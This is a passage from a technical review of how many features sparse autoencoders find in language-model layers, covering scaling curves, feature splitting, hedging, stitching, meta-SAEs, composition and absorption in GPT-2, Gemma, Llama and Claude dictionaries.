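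The theorem also explains some of the failures on artificial data. Plascencia's dictionaries had very low error but used far more active latents than the spark condition could allow. Korznikov and colleagues kept L0 at the right average, but most of their dictionaries left too much error. When every feature in their data was equally common, three of the four types explained only about 67% of the variance and recovered almost no features (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). TopK recovered 99.9%, which they attribute to its strict limit on the number of active latents. The theorems describe dictionaries that already fit the data but do not guarantee that training will find one.

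*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a theoretical argument and tests on artificial data to show that sparse autoencoders generally recover all the features only when the features are extremely sparse.

The guarantees also require unrealistic amounts of data. For 512 features with at most five present at once, which is similar to Conjecture's artificial data, Garfinkle and Hillar give a sample size of about 590 trillion. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and experiments succeed with far less data. The guarantee for overly wide dictionaries is similarly conservative. If the combinations in the data are runs of five neighbouring features arranged in a circle, each latent beyond 512 reduces the number of features guaranteed to be recovered by four, so at 640 latents the theorem guarantees none. Conjecture's dictionaries still recovered nearly all the features at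 4,096 latents. Some limit on width is unavoidable, however, because a dictionary with one latent per sample fits any data perfectly.

For language models, the bigger problem is that the theorems assume a true sparse dictionary exists. They start with vectors generated from F fixed directions, plus small noise, and show that a good enough fit must recover those directions. On the circle, where the data fill every direction, there is still a smallest width for each error when one latent is active, but that width isn't a feature count because the data have no features that occur one at a time. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that checking a candidate dictionary and its activations against their conditions could confirm that the dictionary is unique, though no efficient way to do this is known in general. Current autoencoders probably have too much error to meet those conditions. The ones Korznikov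 and colleagues trained on language models left about 15% of the variance unexplained, even with 32 latents per dimension.

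## Does the loss level off as dictionaries get wider?

In the main experiments on language models, the loss was still falling at the largest width, though later doublings helped less than early ones. Leask and colleagues, for example, trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. Each dictionary had twice as many latents as the one before, and all eight had the same sparsity penalty and the same 300 million training tokens.

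| Latents (N) | N/d | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Fall from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

A researcher who accepts a loss of 2.22 needs 1,536 latents and would report 2 features per dimension. One who wants a loss of 1.46 would report 16, and one who wants 1.14 would report 128. The layer is the same in all three cases and L0 is similar, so the answers differ almost entirely because the target losses differ, and these figures give no reason to prefer one target over another.

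Each doubling of dictionary width cuts the loss by a smaller percentage, falling from 18% to 6%, whereas a pure power law would give the same percentage each time. A curve that levels off at 0.94, with the remaining distance shrinking by 27% at each doubling, passes within about 0.02 of all eight values. On that curve, reaching a loss of 1.00 would take roughly 2,000 latents per dimension, and no width would reach 0.90.

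The bend is probably weaker than it looks in the data, for two reasons. The narrowest dictionaries had a lower L0, which raised their loss and made the first few drops in loss look larger. The widest ones may also have been undertrained. On the same layer, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs to converge grows roughly as N^0.6, so a dictionary 128 times wider needs about 18 times as many tokens. They used TopK autoencoders, so the exponent may not apply exactly here.

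### A scaling law with a floor

In 2024, Gao and colleagues also measured how the loss depends on width and sparsity together, using TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-4. They state the loss as the unexplained share of the variance. Their fit for N latents, of which k are active, is

L(N, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k ln N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, this simplifies to

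L(N, 32) ≈ 1.49 · N^(−0.163) + 0.199

The first term falls by about 11% each time the width doubles. The second, which Gao and colleagues call the irreducible loss, does not depend on N. According to the fit, then, no dictionary with 32 active latents can explain more than about 80% of the variance, however wide it is. Solving the equation for N gives the width that each target requires:

| Target loss | Width with 32 active latents | Width with 128 active latents |
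|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.9 million | 70,000 |
| 0.30 | 16 million | 400,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 billion | 4.4 million |
| 0.22 | 250 billion | 48 million |
| 0.19 | none | 10 billion |

The larger widths are extrapolations and should not be taken literally. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their widest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, to convergence, so even that width is not part of a consistent series. But the pattern does not depend on the exact values. Near the floor, a slightly lower target requires a much wider dictionary. With 32 active latents, going from 0.30 to 0.25 takes about 67 times as many latents. Allowing 128 active latents instead reduces the width needed for 0.25 from a billion to a few million. Any estimate of features per dimension based on these widths would therefore depend on both the target and the number of active latents.

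The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, because a sufficiently wide dictionary can reconstruct any vector, but their fits were much worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones take far more latents to reconstruct.

In the extreme case, a component could be pure noise. For autoencoders trained on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the loss fell only as N^(−0.04), compared with about N^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small. At these rates, halving the loss takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and over 30 million times as many for the Gaussian vectors. The loss from a noise component would therefore look constant over any range of widths researchers can train. If this explanation is right, a researcher who sets a target close to the floor will add huge numbers of latents to fit noise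 and then count them as features.

Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing losses across widths is not entirely fair. A wider dictionary offers more ways to choose the k active latents, so the choice carries more information about the vector and a low error is easier to reach. They found that, with k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same loss. This might mean larger models store more features, but it could also mean 32 active latents are a tighter restriction on a larger model.

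### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

A falling loss does not show what the added latents represent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of latents per dimension.

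Dead latents made up about 2% of the narrowest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the widest, leaving roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live ones. The widest dictionary had more than four times as many live latents as the middle one, and it covered more concepts. This counts against the Conjecture team's rule that dead latents begin to appear near the right width, which would give the layer at most a few million features.

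To measure coverage, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

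Whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how often its name occurs in text. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. Width then indicates roughly how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent, but not how many concepts there are in total.

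The rule is based on concepts with unambiguous one-word names, and the team counted frequencies by searching for the name, which produces false matches for words such as "lead". They also could not tell which dataset's frequency determines the threshold, because the autoencoder's training data and the model's own were very similar. The difference matters for counting because, if the threshold depends on the autoencoder's data, a missing latent would be weak evidence of how strongly the model represents the concept.

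The widest dictionary was incomplete as a list of concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They had no estimate of the total number of features and thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". They also expected that finding all the features, across all layers, would take much more compute than training the model did.

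However, a reconstruction can contain information about something that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. The test therefore shows that the dictionary lacks dedicated latents for many concepts the model has learned, but not that the layer has a separate feature for each of them.

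### How a finite count can leave no visible end

If dictionaries learn common features first, a layer could have a definite number of features and still produce a loss curve with no visible end. Suppose that the layer has F features, ranked from the most to the least common, and that the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−(1+α) for some positive α. Suppose also that all features have the same value when present, that interference is negligible, and that a dictionary of width N perfectly represents the N most common features. The loss is then the combined energy of the features that are left out:

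loss ∝ Σ i^−(1+α), summed from i = N + 1 to F

Replacing the sum with an integral gives, apart from a constant factor,

loss ∝ N^−α − F^−α

If the list of features never ended, the second term would be zero and the loss would be a pure power law. The finite list lowers the loss by a share of (N/F)^α. With α = 0.5 and F = 100 million, N^−α is 0.001 at one million latents and F^−α is 0.0001, so the loss is only 10% lower than it would be with no end:

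| Latents | Loss compared with an endless list |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% lower |
| 100,000 | 3% lower |
| 1 million | 10% lower |
| 10 million | 32% lower |
| 100 million | zero |

Between 10,000 and one million latents, the curve's local exponent rises from about 0.51 to 0.56. Someone who trained dictionaries in that range would probably fit a power law with an exponent slightly above 0.5 and see no sign that it ends. If the layer had 1,000 dimensions, it would store 100,000 features per dimension, while the widest of these dictionaries would have 1,000 latents per dimension.

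The finite list makes the curve steeper on logarithmic axes as N approaches F. The measured curves become shallower, so their flattening is not a sign that the features are running out. One could argue that an approaching end is present but hidden by a floor. If the loss has a floor e from some other source, then for any width below F

loss = c·N^−α + (e − c·F^−α)

The part in brackets does not depend on N, so a fit returns it as a single number and cannot separate e from F. In the fit to the GPT-2 dictionaries above, this number is 0.94. The same fitted curve, up to 98,304 latents, could come from any of the following layers:

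- 200,000 features and a floor of 1.09
- 1 million features and a floor of 1.01
- an endless list of features and a floor of 0.94

The first two correspond to about 260 and 1,300 features per dimension. To tell these layers apart, a researcher would need an independent measurement of the floor or a dictionary wide enough to reach the end of the list.

The derivation assumes a particular distribution of feature frequencies, and the real distribution may be different. Gao and colleagues found that in their GPT-2 autoencoders, the logarithm of a latent's frequency roughly follows a bell curve, although latents don't necessarily correspond to features. A power law in the loss doesn't confirm the assumption either, because features that vary continuously can also produce one.

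How much error the missing features can explain depends heavily on α. With α = 0.5 and 100 million features, a dictionary of one million latents misses less than 0.1% of the energy. In the limiting case α = 0, frequency is proportional to 1/i. This is Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, and Templeton and colleagues speculate that it may be connected to their frequency rule. With α = 0, the same dictionary would miss about 24% of the energy, and each doubling of width would lower the loss by the same absolute amount until the features ran out. The GPT-2 dictionaries do not fit that pattern, because their absolute improvement per doubling shrank from 0.50 to 0.07.

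### What the remaining error consists of

Wide dictionaries still leave enough error to worsen the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent autoencoder, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. If undiscovered features cause most of this error, then wider dictionaries should eventually remove it, and we might at least learn something about F from the final width.

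In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that there may be a vast number of very rare features. The widest Claude dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but the model also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumes each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places and infers that the model has at least a hundred times the roughly 13 million features found so far, or more than a billion. He adds that a network may have features for memorized passages of text, and that the rarest features may be impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

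The estimate assumes that each place has its own feature. The New York example suggests that the layer might instead represent a coffee shop through a combination of more general features. A model could also know a fact without representing it as a feature in its middle layer. But if Olah is right, and the missing billion features are about a hundred times rarer than the rarest ones found, an average token would contain about one of them, compared with up to 300 active latents. They would then barely affect the loss unless they had unusually large values. So although they are a good reason to doubt that a dictionary is complete, they don't explain well why up to 35% of the variance is unexplained.

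In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of publicly available autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they calculated the error vector x − x̂ on many tokens and then found the linear map that best predicts it from the activation vector x.

If a dictionary merely lacks latents for some features, those features still contribute to x along fixed directions, so a linear map should recover much of what is missing. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. This share was smaller for wider dictionaries, as expected if they had fewer features left to learn.

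Engels and colleagues call the part that the map could not predict "nonlinear error". In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, it stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionaries widened at a fixed L0, so widening reduced only the linear part.

They extrapolated these trends for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with an L0 of about 60. The total error approached a constant that was higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain at any width. On this account, only the part of the error that declines with width comes from features the dictionary has not yet learned. A researcher who chose a target error below the constant would never reach it by adding latents, even if the layer had a modest number of features and the dictionary had found them all.

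Engels and colleagues found further support for the distinction when they trained new autoencoders on the two parts of the error separately. The one trained on nonlinear error reached a higher loss and had latents that were harder to interpret, which suggests that this part contains fewer undiscovered features. But both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

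Engels and colleagues tested whether part of the nonlinear error came from the encoder choosing the wrong latent activations. When they replaced the encoder with a search for good activations on each input, the nonlinear error fell only very slightly. It fell more when they also used the outputs of autoencoders from earlier parts of the model. At least some of the nonlinear error therefore has structure that other dictionaries can capture, which is evidence that it is not all noise.

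They also found that wide dictionaries do badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. The size of each token's error in a narrow dictionary, multiplied by a constant, predicted its size in a wider one well. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the missing-feature explanation, in which a token's error should drop sharply once the dictionary gains the latent it lacked. It would be less surprising if difficult tokens contained many missing features at once and a wider dictionary learned only a few of them.

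The split between linear and nonlinear error does not give a feature count either. A linear map can predict anything confined to a limited set of directions, including a component that is active on every token and contains no sparse features. Engels and colleagues checked that the map was not mostly correcting activations that the autoencoder had made too small, but some of the linear error could still come from such dense components. They also observed the constant nonlinear share in middle layers at the available widths, and only assume that it continues at larger ones.

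## What do latents represent as the dictionary widens?

Widening a dictionary brings its width closer to the number of features, F, only if the added latents represent missing features or separate blended ones. An added latent may instead represent a combination of features that already had latents, which increases the width without adding any new features. Researchers have found plausible examples of each.

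### Narrow dictionaries blend correlated features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, a latent that mainly represents one feature often picks up part of another instead of representing the first exactly and ignoring the other. They call this effect hedging.

One demonstration used an autoencoder with a single latent and data with two features at right angles, each with value 1 when present. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned the more common one exactly. In a second case, one feature was a special case of the other, occurring on 20% of the inputs that contained the general feature and on no others. The latent then pointed partly toward the specific feature, and its cosine with that feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general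 one.

The reconstruction loss causes this. In the experiment, the general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the specific feature on 5%. A latent that points exactly along the general feature misses the specific one on those 5%, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting the latent by 13° adds a small error on the 20% but removes a larger one on the 5%, which lowers the average to about 0.038 (ignoring the autoencoder's constant vector). A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the tilted latent is active on the same inputs as the untilted one. One latent therefore represents two features, and the dictionary's width undercounts them.

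To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside a copy without the extra latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how much the old directions differed between the two versions along the new latents, and subtracted the difference along 64 random directions. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the result was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones. It was still above zero at 65,536 latents (about 28 per dimension), the widest they tested.

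In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 responded to the code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

Chanin and colleagues think dictionaries for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than there are features. Their measurement is consistent with this but does not establish it, because an old latent would probably also shift if the new latent merely covered part of the old one's range in more detail, whether or not the model treats that part as a separate feature.

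### Splitting in a one-layer model

The best-known examples of feature splitting come from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. One involves base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-latent dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

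Of the three latents, one responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This distinction matters for predicting the next token. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token almost never follows the first, and the digit latent does much less to promote digits as the next token. The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces. They then found that it responds more strongly to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

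As with the Arabic latents, we can't tell from this how many features the model has. It might have three separate features for three kinds of base64. Or it might have one feature for base64 and others for "digit" and "encodes text", with each latent standing for a combination. Both descriptions fit the activations of these latents.

The pattern is more complicated for technical writing. The narrowest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical settings, and Bricken and colleagues tracked them through the wider dictionaries. They linked two latents if their activations had a cosine similarity above about 0.4 on the tokens where one of them was active. More specific latents replaced a general one for "the" in mathematical prose, and these also differed in their effect on predictions. The general latent promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a version for machine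 learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

Latents merged as well as split from one width to the next, so the links between them did not form a tree. In a tree, every narrow latent would belong to one broad latent, and a researcher could treat widening the dictionary as repeated subdivision. A narrow latent with two broad parents may be a combination of them, in which case it adds to the dictionary's width without adding a feature.

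Bricken and colleagues think splitting also explains some odd latents in their narrowest dictionary, which fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model would gain little from such a latent, since simple statistics about which token follows which could produce the same effect. Their wider dictionaries contain many latents for "P", which fire in different contexts and affect predictions differently. The narrow dictionary had apparently merged these, so the wider dictionaries are probably closer to what the model represents in this case.

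### Stitching two dictionaries together

Individual examples do not show how common each type of latent is. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, devised a way to sort all the latents in a dictionary by moving them into a narrower one. They used the GPT-2 dictionaries whose losses appear in the previous section, starting with the two narrowest, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. The procedure has four steps:

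1. For each latent in the wider dictionary, find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the narrower one.
2. If this cosine is above 0.7, classify the latent as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it resembles something in the narrower dictionary. Otherwise, classify it as novel.
3. Insert the novel latents into the narrower dictionary, so that their contributions add to its output. The error should fall if a latent supplies missing information. It should rise if the narrower dictionary already reconstructs the same thing, because the output then contains it twice.
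4. Swap the reconstruction latents. Link each one to every narrow latent with which it has a cosine above 0.7, then replace the narrow latents in each linked group with the wide ones.

Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match among the 768. The researchers also inserted every latent on its own, including the reconstruction latents, to check whether the cosine predicts the effect on the error:

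| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 657 | 879 |
| Insertion lowered the error | 628 | 281 |
| Insertion raised the error | 29 | 598 |

The classification is therefore good but not perfect, especially for reconstruction latents, nearly a third of which also lowered the error. This may be because the L1 penalty makes activations too small, so a second latent with a similar direction can make up some of the shortfall.

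One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest matches in the narrower dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only 0.30 to 0.35 and responded to words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect". On tokens where the "make sure" latent was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. So the narrower dictionary seems to lack something specific to this phrase.

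Inserting all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%, roughly half of the 18% reduction from the full step from 768 to 1,536 latents, but it also raised L0. Leask and colleagues extended the method and found that a swap on its own usually raised the error but almost always lowered L0. When they inserted the novel latents first, the swaps also lowered the error on average. Much of the benefit of the reconstruction latents is therefore that they describe the same information with fewer active latents.

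The same procedure worked on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but inserting latents stopped helping at a cosine similarity of about 0.4 rather than 0.7. So no single threshold separates old latents from new ones in every model, and Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary.

### Are the unmatched latents new features?

If every unmatched latent were a new feature and every matched one a repetition, the two narrowest dictionaries would contain 768 + 657 = 1,425 distinct features, or 1.9 per dimension. Bussmann and Leask extended this by going through the GPT-2 dictionaries from narrow to wide and keeping each latent that had no close match among those already kept. They had kept 10,485 latents after the dictionary of 12,288, and about 40,000, or 52 per dimension, after the dictionary of 49,152.

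These totals imply that the share of unmatched latents hardly fell, from 43% for the dictionary of 1,536 latents to about 40% for the dictionaries of 24,576 and 49,152 combined. If each unmatched latent represents a new feature, there is no sign that new features are running out. The totals probably overstate the number of features, though, because the researchers compared each latent only with those they had kept. In a chain of latents where each closely resembles the one before, a later latent could differ enough from the first to be added to the list as new.

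Some latents would also lack a match because training is partly random. This effect is small for the GPT-2 dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with an L1 penalty, the type that Bussmann and Leask used. A comparison of narrow and wide TopK dictionaries could therefore show many unmatched latents even if the extra width had added nothing.

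The cosine threshold can also misclassify a latent as novel. Suppose a latent combines three features at right angles in equal parts, and the narrower dictionary has a latent for each feature. The combined latent has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three, so it falls below the 0.7 threshold and counts as novel even though all its parts are already present. Insertion helps catch these cases, because adding such a latent would usually count the same information twice and raise the error. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the error, which suggests that most of them are not pure combinations of this type.

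Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions places no limit on how similar their activations are. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or have orthogonal directions but proportional activations on every input. Leask and colleagues found that the two measures of similarity agreed well in their narrowest dictionaries when the decoder cosine was above 0.5, but this is little evidence about latents with lower cosines, which are the most likely to be new.

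Evidence from a larger model has similar limits. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries with 8 and 32 latents per dimension on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and collected 36 latents with similar decoder directions, 24 of them from the wide dictionary. One latent from the wide dictionary responded only to Brexit, while the most similar latent in the narrow dictionary was about historical movements in general. The researchers concluded that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features, not just frequent combinations of old ones.

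The Brexit latent shows that the wide dictionary is more specific. However, the narrow dictionary might have latents for Britain, the European Union and referendums that together describe Brexit fairly well. Comparing the Brexit latent with only its nearest narrow latent can't rule this out. That would require trying to build the Brexit direction from several narrow latents at once. The example also comes from one hand-picked cluster, so it doesn't indicate how many of the wide dictionary's roughly 131,000 latents are new.

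### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues tested directly for combinations by training a sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. Their training data were the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. If the original latents were unrelated to one another, so few meta-latents should reconstruct their directions poorly.

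The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. By a rough estimate, a meta-SAE of this size would explain well under a fifth of the variance in random 768-dimensional directions, so the latents share a great deal of structure. Many of the decompositions also make sense. For example, the latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

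To check this on a larger sample, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each latent and meta-latent. For 1,000 latents, they then showed the model the descriptions of the latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, which can be ruled out with little detail. The model had also written each meta-latent's description from the latents that use it, which could include the correct answer.

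Comparing the meta-latents with ordinary dictionaries gives better evidence that wide dictionaries contain combinations. Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in the 3,072-latent GPT-2 dictionary, which was trained on the layer's activations rather than on other latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary of about the same width and retrained the encoder, the fit became only slightly worse. So a wide dictionary's latents are, to a considerable extent, sums of a narrow dictionary's latents, as one would expect if the sparsity penalty favours composed latents.

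The original dictionary has 49,152 / 768 = 64 latents per dimension, while the meta-SAE has 2,304 / 768 = 3. If the meta-latents were the real features, the original dictionary's width would overstate the number of features per dimension by a factor of about 21.

But the smaller number leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. If we treat explained variance as a share of each direction's squared length, a typical rebuilt direction has a cosine of about 0.74 with the original, an angle of 42°. That would barely pass the stitching test's threshold for a match. The unexplained part could be noise from training, but it could equally be what makes the Einstein latent specific to Einstein rather than another famous German scientist.

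Shared parts do not prove that a latent is a combination either. Bussmann and Leask mention that the narrowest GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for individual days. They also note that the weekday direction is close to the average of the day directions. A meta-SAE could therefore explain much of "Monday" and "Tuesday" with one weekday meta-latent. The model might still represent each day as a separate feature, with directions that overlap because the days have similar effects on what comes next.

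The figure of 3 meta-latents per dimension is not a measurement of the layer either, since the researchers chose the number of meta-latents just as they chose the number of latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses meta-SAEs one quarter as wide as the dictionaries they decompose. At that ratio, the GPT-2 dictionary would have 16 meta-latents per dimension.

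That study also shows that the amount of shared structure depends on the training method. With about four active meta-latents per direction, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the widest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% in the Matryoshka dictionary of the same width. The shared part grew with width for BatchTopK and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka. *MetaSAEs* (2026) intervenes more directly by training a dictionary of 20,480 latents together with a meta-SAE of 1,800 and penalizing the dictionary for every latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild.

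## Why does a sparsity penalty reward splitting?

One composed latent can replace several active latents, which lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

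Suppose the six features have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and each has value 1 when present. The activation vector for a blue square is then w_blue + w_square. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it with two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses only its "blue square" latent, whose decoder direction is (w_blue + w_square)/√2, which also has length 1. That latent's activation is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 29% lower with the nine-latent dictionary.

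An ordinary encoder can compute this latent. It adds the blue and square values, multiplies the sum by √2, subtracts √2 and applies a ReLU. The result is √2 for a blue square and zero for a blue circle or a red square.

With m attributes of n values each, a dictionary of single values needs mn latents and costs m per input, while a dictionary of full combinations needs n^m latents and costs √m. There are also intermediate options. For four attributes of ten values:

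| Each latent stands for | Latents | Active per input | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| one value | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| a pair of values | 200 | 2 | 2.83 |
| all four values | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

If the layer stores the 40 values in 40 dimensions, it stores one feature per dimension, but these dictionaries have 1, 5 and 250 latents per dimension.

The numbers grow just as quickly in a real task. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". The sentences vary in the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two. With 216 names, there are 434 attribute values but about 93,000 combinations. The paper describes one latent per combination as the worst case, because changing a single name would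 mean replacing the whole description of the sentence.

### Competition for a limited number of latents

When width is limited, a composed latent takes a slot that a missing feature could have used. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that common combinations can crowd out rare features this way.

Suppose a dictionary has latents for two common features and room for one more, which could represent either the pair occurring together or a third, rare feature. With λ = 0.1, and accounting for how the L1 penalty shrinks activations, a latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the pair occurs, while a latent for the rare feature lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The pair latent therefore lowers the average loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the rare feature. This means composed latents can appear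 long before a dictionary has found every feature, so its width can overcount the common features while the rare ones are still missing.

Widening the dictionary did not guarantee a latent for every name in the name task. Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents on a 64-dimensional part of GPT-2 small. They often found a latent for every name in the "Mary" role, but never for more than 22 names in the "John" role. The model represents the "John" names somewhat more weakly, which may partly explain this, so composition is not necessarily the cause.

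In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces composed latents. Their data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one feature from each set. A small network stored each set as a pair of opposite directions in two dimensions. Autoencoders trained on the resulting vectors mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four features, over a wide range of learning rates and penalties.

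They did so even when the two feature values varied independently. This is surprising because a "blue square" latent then has the wrong proportions for most blue squares, but a second composed latent can correct them. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1 with the true directions and 0.94 with the composed ones, so the advantage falls from 29% to 6%.

Some autoencoders still learned combinations when 75% of inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, the true directions should have the lower penalty in that case, 0.63 against 0.77, so the penalty alone doesn't explain this result, and training probably settled on a worse solution. The example also unusually favors composition, because there are as many combinations as features and composing them needs no extra width. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to learn the true features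 when the sets are large and each combination is rare.

### Absorption

Composition also needs no extra width when one feature occurs only together with another, more general one. The latent for the general feature can then stay inactive whenever the specific feature is present, because the specific latent supplies both directions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

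They demonstrated it with four features at right angles and a dictionary of four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four exactly. They then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did. The rarer feature's latent then pointed along the sum of the two features' directions, as in the proof that Plascencia cites, and the common feature's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both.

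Without absorption, these two latents would have an average L1 penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the general latent is active on only 20% of inputs, and the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.27. There are still as many latents as features, but one latent has the wrong direction and the other is inactive on a fifth of the inputs where its feature is present.

A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B contained a similar case. One latent appeared to represent "starts with S", but it was silent on the word "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction (a cosine of 0.12), but the latent was so strongly active that it supplied about as much of that direction as the general latent normally would. Removing the "short" latent's contribution damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing everything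 in that contribution except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

Absorption makes it unclear what a count of latents includes. The network's "starts with S" feature is spread over a general latent and an unknown number of word latents. If a wider dictionary had a latent for every word that starts with S, the general latent would no longer be needed. The count would then include many word latents but none for the spelling feature, even though the network uses that feature.

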